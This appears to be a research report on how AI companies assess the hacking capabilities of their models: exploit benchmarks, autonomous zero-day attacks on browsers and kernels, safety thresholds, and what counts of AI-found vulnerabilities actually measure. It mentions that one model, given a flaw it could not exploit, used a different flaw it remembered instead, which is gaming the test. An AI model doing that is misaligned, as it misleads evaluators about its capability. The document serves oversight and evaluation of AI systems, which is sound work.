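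The evidence from open-source software is easier to check. OpenAI had reported flaws to projects including OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines, the encryption library GnuTLS, the programming language PHP, and Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. These reports had led to fourteen CVE numbers, though in two cases someone else had reported the same flaw. Several of the listed flaws are memory errors in encryption software.

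By June, OpenAI had counted more than 30 million scanned commits in over 30,000 codebases. Reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed. The number of fixed findings is a better sign of usefulness than the total number of findings, because somebody thought each one was worth dealing with.

### High, with more than 400 kernel flaws

OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models below Critical, the level for models that can, without human help, either develop zero-day exploits for many hardened systems or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them, could identify vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits but could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, OpenAI reported that the model likewise found bugs and exploit building blocks but did not produce a full exploit. Irregular's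 *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached the same conclusion about hardened targets, although the model did find and exploit zero-days in real products in Irregular's tests.

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI introduced a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists what it had found:

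- two unknown flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which together broke out of one of the engine's internal protections;
- at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, including a chain that gave an untrusted app greater privileges;
- three critical flaws in a popular database, with a route to running code remotely;
- more than 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system that could let an attacker gain privileges.

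Google fixed the V8 problem and gave it a CVE number. In the same announcement, OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical, saying it had improved on some specialised tasks "but not sufficiently".

This is the hardest of OpenAI's pairs of statements to reconcile. Three of the four items involve hardened or critical systems, and the list is long enough to make "many" plausible. OpenAI has two reasonable defences. First, a flaw that can lead to higher privileges is not yet an exploit, so the 400 kernel flaws count for less than their number suggests, and the V8 attack would still have had to escape the browser's outer sandbox. Second, Critical excludes human help, and OpenAI's staff used the model "extensively" without reporting how much they guided it. But OpenAI put off publishing a system card for the model, so readers of the announcement had the discoveries and the verdict without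 the tests that connected them.

### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

By then OpenAI had already warned about another model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after further tests, it strengthened the wording to say that Astra "meets" Critical, and it released the model two days later. In October, Google used only the weaker wording for Gemini 4 Argon.

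Benchmark scores alone would not have justified the change. In ExploitBench, the model receives a known V8 flaw and the patch that fixed it, then tries to build an exploit. Astra scored 100 percent, meaning that at least one of five attempts on each of the 41 flaws ended with the model running its own code. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the score may be inflated, because the flaws are old enough for the model to have seen them in training. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different published flaw from memory.

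OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. OpenAI had asked only for exploits of known flaws, but during this test Astra also found the two zero-days, which helped it. Since the set includes flaws from August, OpenAI probably finished it after its first announcement, which would make it part of the new evidence behind "meets".

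For another internal test, Sandbox Bench, OpenAI chose 22 pieces of software resembling those in its own systems. Each had an exploitable flaw, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days, still unknown to the public. Google's model cards don't include this kind of test. The table gives the results alongside those of three other tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
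| Sandbox Bench: exploiting mostly unknown flaws | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: reverse engineering without source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber: real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench: long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The strongest evidence came from work that was more like a demonstration than a test. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to compromise a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, each through previously unknown flaws. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. This rule avoided the ambiguity of the earlier cases, the React flaws and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra had the source code, web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model working on parts of the problem.

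Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Their request was technically a human intervention, but it supplied a new target and no expertise. Astra took less than 12 hours to produce a working kernel exploit against a hardened system. OpenAI first reported that Astra combined several flaws to gain full control of the operating system, but according to the system card, it found several and used one.

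Irregular's results partly conflict with those of OpenAI's experts. Astra found and exploited zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, including one that let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Irregular may have set up its targets more strictly, or given the model less time or fewer subagents, and it did keep Astra off the public internet. It is therefore unclear how many hardened systems Astra could defeat, which matters because the threshold requires "many".

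## What did Anthropic conclude about the models behind its bug counts?

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's safety framework doesn't define a dangerous level of hacking ability, so unlike Google and OpenAI, the company did not decide whether its model had reached one. It described what the model could do and chose safeguards by judgement. Two months later it withheld a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, largely because of its hacking skills, though the framework did not require this.

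### A capability without a threshold

Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when Anthropic announced the 500 flaws, sets thresholds for two dangers: AI that helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that automates AI research. A model that reaches a threshold needs stronger protections, which Anthropic groups into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

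Anthropic covered cyberattacks in a separate entry, "Cyber Operations". It described a model that could significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. The Frontier Model Forum included this description in its comparison of companies' cyber thresholds, but Anthropic had not made it a threshold, so a model could match it without triggering any particular safeguard.

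Anthropic said it had not set a threshold for cyber abilities because it did not yet know exactly where the threshold should be or what protections it should require. It also thought these abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger protections unnecessary. It promised to test models before or after release and to consider giving access in stages. It planned to work out the threshold in a later version of the policy, but no version up to July 2026 contains one.

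| Version | In force from | Treatment of cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Under ongoing assessment, with no threshold |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Absent from the four thresholds |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Absent from the four thresholds |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a complete rewrite of the policy and drops the entry on cyber operations. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of both kinds, AI systems with opportunities for serious sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers the same four subjects. In the months between, Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons once and its threshold for automated research twice. It was paying close attention to its thresholds, so the omission of cyber looks deliberate.

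Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the 500 flaws, under the ASL-3 standard, and determined that it did not cross the next thresholds for weapons or AI research. Neither of these formal results covers hacking, for which Anthropic could only describe the model's abilities and decide what precautions they called for.

### More than 500 flaws

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that general-purpose language models could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers if they had a specially built toolkit. In July, it published evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, carried out with Pattern Labs, the firm that also tested GPT-5. Anthropic reported "especially notable improvement over previous models" for Opus 4. The evaluation is a useful baseline because it shows that the company then measured progress with an outside firm's tests.

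For its February 2026 search, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tried Opus 4.6 on open-source code before the model's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), which appeared on release day. (A red team tests a system by attacking it or by looking for dangerous uses.) According to SC Media (2026), the model worked in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with ordinary utilities and fuzzers but no custom harness. It looked for memory corruption in the latest versions of several projects. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers selected the software and told the model to find security flaws, but the model chose its own methods.

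Anthropic counted more than 500 previously unknown high-severity flaws. The Hacker News (2026) lists three of the affected projects: Ghostscript, which processes PDF and PostScript files; OpenSC, which works with smart cards; and CGIF, which creates GIF images.

Anthropic described the flaws as validated, but a crash is enough to confirm a memory flaw without showing that an attacker could exploit it. A commenter on security expert Schneier's blog post *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days* (2026) complained that Anthropic had given details of only three of the hundreds of flaws, and that it was unclear how anyone could exploit the one in OpenSC.

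The simple setup makes the result more relevant to safety than Big Sleep's early discoveries, which depended on a purpose-built harness. An attacker with access to Opus 4.6 could have assembled much the same tools for free. Anthropic's staff still chose promising software, specified a type of flaw that is easy to confirm and checked the results, but a competent attacker could do those things too.

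### What the Opus 4.6 system card concluded

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the discoveries as evidence about the model's abilities. It wrote that the model was "more useful for discovering vulnerabilities at scale" and referred readers to the announcement for details. OpenAI first used new discoveries this way that September, when it assessed GPT-6 Astra.

The card describes two kinds of attack that worried Anthropic. In the first, unskilled groups use AI to attack larger numbers of poorly protected targets, or elite attackers use it to run many operations at once. In the second, a model carries out very advanced operations by itself, so that a state with few resources can act like one of the best-equipped hacking groups. These descriptions are similar to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds, but Anthropic attached no consequences to them.

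Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 mainly with capture-the-flag challenges. The model had a standard set of hacking tools and 30 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it.

| Type of challenge | Solved |
|---|---|
| Attacking websites | 13 of 13 |
| Breaking cryptography | 16 of 18 |
| Exploiting insecure programs on a remote server | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | 6 of 6 |
| Attacking networks of several machines | 5 of 5 |

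(Some of these totals differ from the card's descriptions of the tests, which give nine exploitation challenges, for example, and four network challenges.)

Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations", meaning the tests had become too easy to track further progress. This was clearly true of Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges. On a single attempt, the model solved 93 percent of the tasks Anthropic used, compared with 79 percent for Opus 4.5 and 60 percent for Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts, it solved them all. Anthropic later found that it had marked some correct answers as wrong, so the 93 percent figure may be too low.

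In CyberGym, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Opus 4.6 succeeded 66 percent of the time on its first attempt, and Mythos Preview scored 83 percent two months later, so the test could still distinguish between the two models. The exploitation challenges also still had some room to measure improvement, and they tested an ability that the bug count did not measure.

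Anthropic considered the network challenges key indicators of catastrophic risk, and Opus 4.6 solved all of them. None was harder than medium difficulty, so solving them did not show that the model could bring down a well-defended organisation. But the challenges gave Anthropic no stronger evidence that the model was safe, and the company had no rule for what should follow a perfect score. By contrast, when Gemini 4 Argon completed every attack scenario in Google's tests, Google's framework required the company to say whether it could still rule out the danger threshold.

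Anthropic instead weighed its test results together with its experts' experience and its knowledge of real attacks. Criminals had already used its models in extortion attempts, and a group it believed was state-sponsored had used them to automate part of an espionage campaign. The company concluded that Opus 4.6 failed many of the hardest tasks but was "meaningfully useful for many non-trivial" ones, and that this justified new safeguards. It added faster ways to detect misuse and warned that it might block malicious requests as they arrived, even if that caused some problems for legitimate researchers.

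In an outside safety evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, spent a week testing how well Opus 4.6 solved hundreds of challenges by itself and how well it helped experts with real tasks. The testing also uncovered new vulnerabilities in open-source and closed-source software, of the kind that companies usually announce in a showcase.

### Could the models exploit what they found in Firefox?

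A month after the announcement, Anthropic published a direct comparison of the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe a two-week search of the Firefox browser with Opus 4.6. They chose Firefox because it is complex and unusually well tested. The model could reproduce many old Firefox flaws, but those might have been in its training data, so the team had it search the current version for new ones.

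Opus 4.6 reported its first new flaw in Firefox after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted it, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each case. They submitted 112 reports after scanning nearly 6,000 files. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Those 14 are equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

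Ben Asher and colleagues then gave Opus 4.6 the flaws and asked it to build exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. They ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and the model produced a working exploit in only two cases. Both worked only because the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox. They concluded that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

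This is good evidence that a model can find many bugs and still have limited ability to attack. But the evidence comes from one browser, Firefox, which is harder to exploit than many of the programs that criminals target. The researchers also expected the gap between finding bugs and exploiting them to close soon. They wrote that Anthropic would need to consider additional safeguards if future models broke through the "exploitation barrier".

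Anthropic had been using an early version of Mythos Preview internally for ten days when this was published on 6 March. The company turned the Firefox experiment into a formal test and reported the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model made five attempts starting from each of 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It had to run its own code to copy a secret file, again without the sandbox.

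| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| March: several hundred attempts on the reported flaws | 2 working exploits | |
| April: attempts starting from 50 categories of crashes | Exploited 1 distinct bug, unreliably | Exploited 4 distinct bugs, reliably |

Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from. Part of its skill was therefore recognising which bugs were worth exploiting. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than its predecessors. Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, improved after the removal. Anthropic suspects it had been recognising the same two bugs as promising but failing to exploit them, and neglecting easier ones.

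Mythos Preview exploited four bugs, compared with 50 categories of crashes, but it could probably have exploited more, because the test let a model succeed by reusing the easiest bug. The result does show that the barrier that had held back Opus 4.6 was much weaker for the next model.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company reported that, with little human guidance, the model could find zero-days in major operating systems and browsers and often turn them into working exploits. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity.

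Anthropic attributed its decision to withhold the model largely to the model's hacking skills, and stated in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card covers cyber in its own section, apart from the assessments that the policy requires. Anthropic's overall conclusion under the policy, that "catastrophic risks remain low", covers biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It does not cover hacking, so it is consistent with the decision to withhold the model.

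The standard tests no longer helped much because Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge on every attempt, and Anthropic said it had shifted its attention to real software. Outside testers provided some of the best evidence about complete attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish one of their private cyber ranges, and it completed a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself.

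An autonomous attack on a weakly defended network comes close to Google's discarded "cyber autonomy" level, and autonomous zero-day exploits for major browsers and operating systems come close to OpenAI's Critical level. Given Anthropic's evidence, either company would at least have had to explain why the model was below its threshold.

The safeguards also reflect the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Anthropic monitored three categories of use. It treated searching for vulnerabilities as ordinary work that could sometimes do harm, developing exploits as high-risk work with some legitimate purposes, and activities such as building computer worms as almost always malicious. It did not automatically block any of them for its vetted partners. For future models released to the public, it planned to block the malicious category and, in many or most cases, exploit development.

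By the summer Anthropic was apparently also limiting the danger by avoiding training that would make a model better at attacking computer systems. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, presents the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the company's strongest model on general release. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that it matched the company's best models on many tasks but was weaker at such attacks, partly because Anthropic had avoided that training. If so, Anthropic was restricting an ability for which its policy still had no threshold.

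### Is it better to have a threshold?

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is good evidence that a company can act responsibly without a formal cyber threshold. The evidence that mattered came from attacks on real software, and Anthropic could respond to it without first deciding whether the model met a definition written a year earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, published GPT-5.6-Cyber's long list of discoveries and had to argue that they fell short of its Critical threshold. Anthropic had also clarified, in version 3.1 of its policy, that it could pause development or take other measures even when the policy did not require them. That version took effect five days before the Mythos announcement.

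A threshold can also measure the wrong ability. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (June 2026) argued that flaws that are public but not yet patched everywhere are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. A company that tested only for zero-day exploits could overlook a model that was mediocre at finding new flaws but excellent at attacking unpatched computers.

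Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair important systems before others had similar tools. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), the red team's account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expected such tools to favour defenders in the long run, because developers could fix bugs before releasing their code. In the short run, they thought attackers might benefit more if companies released the models carelessly. The case for restricting access applies to any model that finds and exploits flaws faster than people can fix them, whether or not a company says it has crossed a threshold.

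But without a rule, Anthropic is as free to release a model as to withhold it. Outsiders can't say whether releasing Opus 4.6 broke or kept a commitment on cyber risk, because the policy set no condition for the release. The same would be true if competitors released something like Mythos Preview and Anthropic followed. Anthropic gave up potential sales by withholding a model in April, which is evidence of good faith, but different people under more commercial pressure might make a future decision.

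The gap also weakens the checks on Anthropic's compliance with its policy. Employees can report violations, and outsiders review whether the company has followed its main procedures, but these checks are of little use when a decision on cyber risk cannot violate the policy. Version 3.0 requires regular risk reports, and Anthropic may include cyber risk in them, but it is not on the list of threats that every report must cover.

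Even where Anthropic has thresholds, its assessments of what models can do increasingly depend on subjective judgements, as the company acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release that model but thought the process behind such decisions "is breaking down". Adding a cyber threshold, even one as vague as Google's, would make Anthropic commit to an answer and give reasons for it, though it would still require judgement and a vague one would give outsiders little to test.

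Anthropic might avoid most of the problems with a fixed definition by making a narrower commitment. It could list in advance the results that would lead it to restrict a model, such as reliable exploits against a fully protected browser, and revise the list as it learned more. It came close in March, when Ben Asher and colleagues tied further safeguards to models breaking the exploitation barrier, but they did not specify what target or success rate would count.

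## What does a count of AI-found vulnerabilities measure?

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) is an unusually complete account of what happens to flaws after a model reports them. It describes a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview and gives a number for each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities of any severity | 23,019 |
| Those the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
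| Those of the 6,202 that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked reports that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked reports confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers (some on the model's rating alone) | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Almost any of these figures could appear in a headline as the number of flaws the model found, and the largest is about 300 times the smallest. The first two are the model's own estimates. Six outside security firms did most of the checking.

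Anthropic also projected that the search has found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws if 62.4 percent of all 6,202 reports hold up, the same share as among those checked. This assumes that the checked reports are typical. In April, Carlini and colleagues described sending the most severe reports to human reviewers first. If that practice continued, the remaining reports may hold up less well. The model's severity ratings had already become less reliable as the sample grew. Carlini and colleagues found that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had downgraded about 31 percent of the real flaws that the model had rated high or critical.

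### What a reader needs to know

Readers can judge an AI's ability from a count only if they know how much searching produced it, how many reports were correct, how serious the flaws were, and whether other tools would have found them too. The table breaks this information into nine facts and compares five showcases. "No" means the company did not disclose the fact.

| | Google: SQLite flaw, 2024 | Google: V8 comparison, July 2026 | OpenAI: Codex Security, March 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026 | Anthropic: open-source search, April–May 2026 |
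|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code searched | Recent changes to SQLite | V8 | 1.2 million commits | V8; other products unnamed | Over 1,000 projects, few named |
| Runs made | No | Equal for each model; number withheld | No | No | About 1,000 on OpenBSD, several hundred on FFmpeg |
| Candidate reports | No | No | 11,353 rated critical or high | No | 23,019 |
| Share confirmed, and by whom | One flaw, fixed by SQLite's developers | 55 issues; no share or checker | No share; 14 CVE numbers in open-source projects | No share; Google fixed the V8 problem | 1,587 of 1,752 checked, mostly by outside firms |
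| Severity, and who graded it | "Probably exploitable", by Google | No | Graded by the agent | Given for some flaws | Graded by the model, then by reviewers |
| Share shown to be exploitable | No exploit | No | No | Some attacks described, no share | Some exploits described, no share |
| Human hours | No | No | No | No | No |
| Money spent | No | No | No | No | Under $20,000 on OpenBSD, about $10,000 on FFmpeg |
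| What existing tools would have found | One fuzzer failed in 150 CPU-hours | Two other models compared, no fuzzer | No | No | Fuzzers had missed one FFmpeg flaw for years |

The OpenBSD search shows why the number of runs matters. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in it that lets an outsider crash the machine. The successful run cost less than $50, but that figure understates the cost of finding the flaw because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of about 1,000 runs cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so the cost per finding was probably a few hundred dollars.

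No company published how many hours people spent on the work, so it is hard to separate the model's skill from that of its operators. A flaw that a model finds overnight by itself adds one to the count, and so does each of MacPherson's React flaws, which a model found only after an expert had guided it through the work.

### Google's V8 comparison

The best-controlled count in these showcases comes from Google's announcement of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Popa and Flynn compared three models on Chrome's V8 component, using a fixed number of calls to each model. They counted only confirmed issues, and each only once, however often a model found it. Flash Cyber found 55 issues, including ten that neither of the other models found. Its parent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, found 47, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 36.

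Fixing the invocations and the target means a model can't get a higher count just by searching for longer or searching worse code. The result is decent evidence that Google's fine-tuning helped the model find a wider range of flaws. It also suggests that different models find partly different flaws, so a defender could benefit from using several.

Popa and Flynn do not report how many issues Flash Cyber missed that another model caught, but their figures put the number between 2 and 38. Flash Cyber shared 45 of its finds with at least one other model. Gemini 3.5 Flash found 47 issues, so Flash Cyber missed at least two of them. If the other two models had no finds in common, Flash Cyber missed 38.

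An equal number of invocations may not mean equal effort, because one call to a large model may involve more reading and cost much more than a call to a small one. Google did not publish the number of invocations or report repeated trials, so luck may explain some of Flash Cyber's eight-issue lead over its parent model (55 to 47). If finds were independent random events, two equally good models would often differ by about ten (the square root of 55 + 47). The counts probably vary less than that because the models searched the same code, and Flash Cyber also beat its parent in Google's other tests. The lead is therefore credible, but its size is uncertain.

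The comparison does not show that Flash Cyber was the best bug-finder available in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was more than five months old by then. Popa and Flynn said that rival models newer than Opus 4.6 refused a related test, on changes to Chrome's code, because of their safeguards. Google also chose the target, V8, which it develops. Google says its models learn to read large projects such as Chromium, so Flash Cyber may have had an advantage on V8 that it would lack on unfamiliar software.

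Neither the count of 55 nor Aardvark's recall figure shows how many reports people had to reject. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) notes that Google published neither false-positive rates nor independent tests in production.

In an Anthropic test with a similar design that also graded the results, Carlini and colleagues gave the company's models one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects. They ranked the worst crash from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 in the lowest two tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5. A count of crashes would show that the newer model produced a little over twice as many, but would not show its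 new ability to take control of fully patched programs.

### What maintainers counted

Software maintainers, who receive the reports and have to decide which ones matter, confirm that AI-found flaws are often real. Their accounts also show how much a total depends on the counting rules.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports 271 bugs that the model found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It normally bases a high rating on the kind of memory error, since it does not usually build an exploit to test whether an attacker could use the bug. A single high-severity bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because the attacker still has to escape the browser's sandbox.

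Counting CVE numbers would have given a much lower total, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally. It filed 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under just three CVE numbers. Counting exploits can instead overstate the number of bugs found. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced working Firefox exploits 181 times in an experiment where Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice. But that figure counts successful attempts, and Anthropic's system card attributes almost all of the model's successes to the same two bugs.

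Anthropic also notes that Mozilla found over ten times as many vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. After the Opus search, Mozilla also built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system, ran many searches in parallel, and added steps to remove duplicates. It credits both the better models and the better harness for the improvement. Mozilla had already found what it calls "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities in early experiments with that harness and Opus 4.6, so the older model's count would probably have risen with the new harness too.

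The results for curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, were much less impressive. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran for the project. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false alarms. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to two or three hundred fixes in curl, though he acknowledged that there were easier bugs left to find when those tools were used.

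Curl's strong security is part of the reason Claude Mythos found only one vulnerability in it, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many in the industry gave that explanation. But curl still had more flaws to find. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, wrote that his company's system found six more vulnerabilities after the maintainers had fixed the one from Mythos. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) announced that the October release would fix 22, one of them significant. Some of these may have been in newer code, and many researchers had searched curl since the Mythos scan. Even so, finding one flaw in a single scan is weak evidence that there were no others.

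Anthropic scanned curl again in November, through a free service for open-source projects, and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs;
- 3 were not bugs;
- 1 was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The curl project confirmed only 11 percent of the reports as vulnerabilities, but 91 percent identified a real problem. The second figure is close to the share of checked reports that proved real in Anthropic's May search, though this may be a coincidence because the two searches concerned flaws of different severity. The low confirmation rate at curl mostly reflects a disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability. The project had recently made its standard stricter, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted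 as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

The Linux kernel, by contrast, assigns CVE numbers generously. A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), gives figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 flaws with CVE numbers each, while release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. Kroah-Hartman hinted that better bug-finding tools were responsible. These are flaws that developers fixed, and many may be old, so the rise does not mean that Linux became three times less safe.

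The kernel's developers have also seen the quality of reports change. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), said the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, and the increase was entirely worthless AI output. In early 2026 the list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct. It had also begun to receive duplicates every day, with different people reporting the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

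These duplicates make it harder to tell what one company's model contributed. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, several researchers tend to find an AI-discovered bug at about the same time, often on the same day. The kernel's developers therefore treat such bugs as public. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explains that they publish the fix but keep the input that triggers the bug private. Adding up several companies' totals would count some flaws twice. A showcase might also credit a model with a flaw that someone else's model would have found the same day.

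### Finding the same bugs with cheaper models

If small, cheap models can find the flaws that Anthropic announced, those flaws are poor evidence that Mythos Preview had a rare ability. Fort tested this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within days of the announcement. Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so Fort had a commercial reason to argue that the system around a model matters more than the model.

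Fort gave eight models the function containing a buffer overflow that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight spotted it, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out all of it. OpenBSD compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other, which gives the wrong answer if they are about two billion apart, and an attacker could supply such a number.

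Giving a model the flawed function gives it much of the answer. If one of a program's 10,000 functions is flawed, identifying it takes as much information as 13 or 14 correct yes-or-no answers, since 2¹³ is 8,192. A researcher who provides the function supplies all of that information, and the model has to decide only whether the function is flawed and why. Fort's prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also gave away part of the "why" by asking the model to consider what happens when the numbers wrap around.

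A reader then suggested testing the models on the repaired FreeBSD function. Three of the models that had found the overflow in every run also reported a vulnerability in the repaired code every time, so their yes-or-no answers did not indicate whether the function was safe. Only one model was right about both versions in every run. Fort published these results and took them as further evidence that a good system must check a model's reports.

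Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing helped. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, asked models to find the vulnerability first in the whole file and then in the function alone. The table shows in how many of eight attempts the model's main finding was at least partly correct.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
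|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

(On the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 did reach the right function in seven attempts, but only after first naming a different bug.)

The difference is large, and even the harder version of the test specified which file to read. But eight attempts are too few to show that a model cannot find a flaw, since a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all eight about two-thirds of the time. Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, though it spread them over many files.

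Fort replies that a well-designed harness narrows the search before passing code to a model for judgement. This is reasonable, but the harness then has to find the right function among thousands without help. AISLE's own discoveries are better evidence for Fort's view than the isolated tests are. By April, the company had more than 180 CVE numbers in over 30 projects, and its six later finds in curl came from a full search. It also rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models and a fuller harness, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, but did not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD one.

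*We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, by another security company, Vidoc Security, goes further and argues that public models already had the abilities that worried Anthropic. But it says the models reproduced the findings or "at least" made meaningful progress on them, and making partial progress on an already published flaw is much easier than discovering it.

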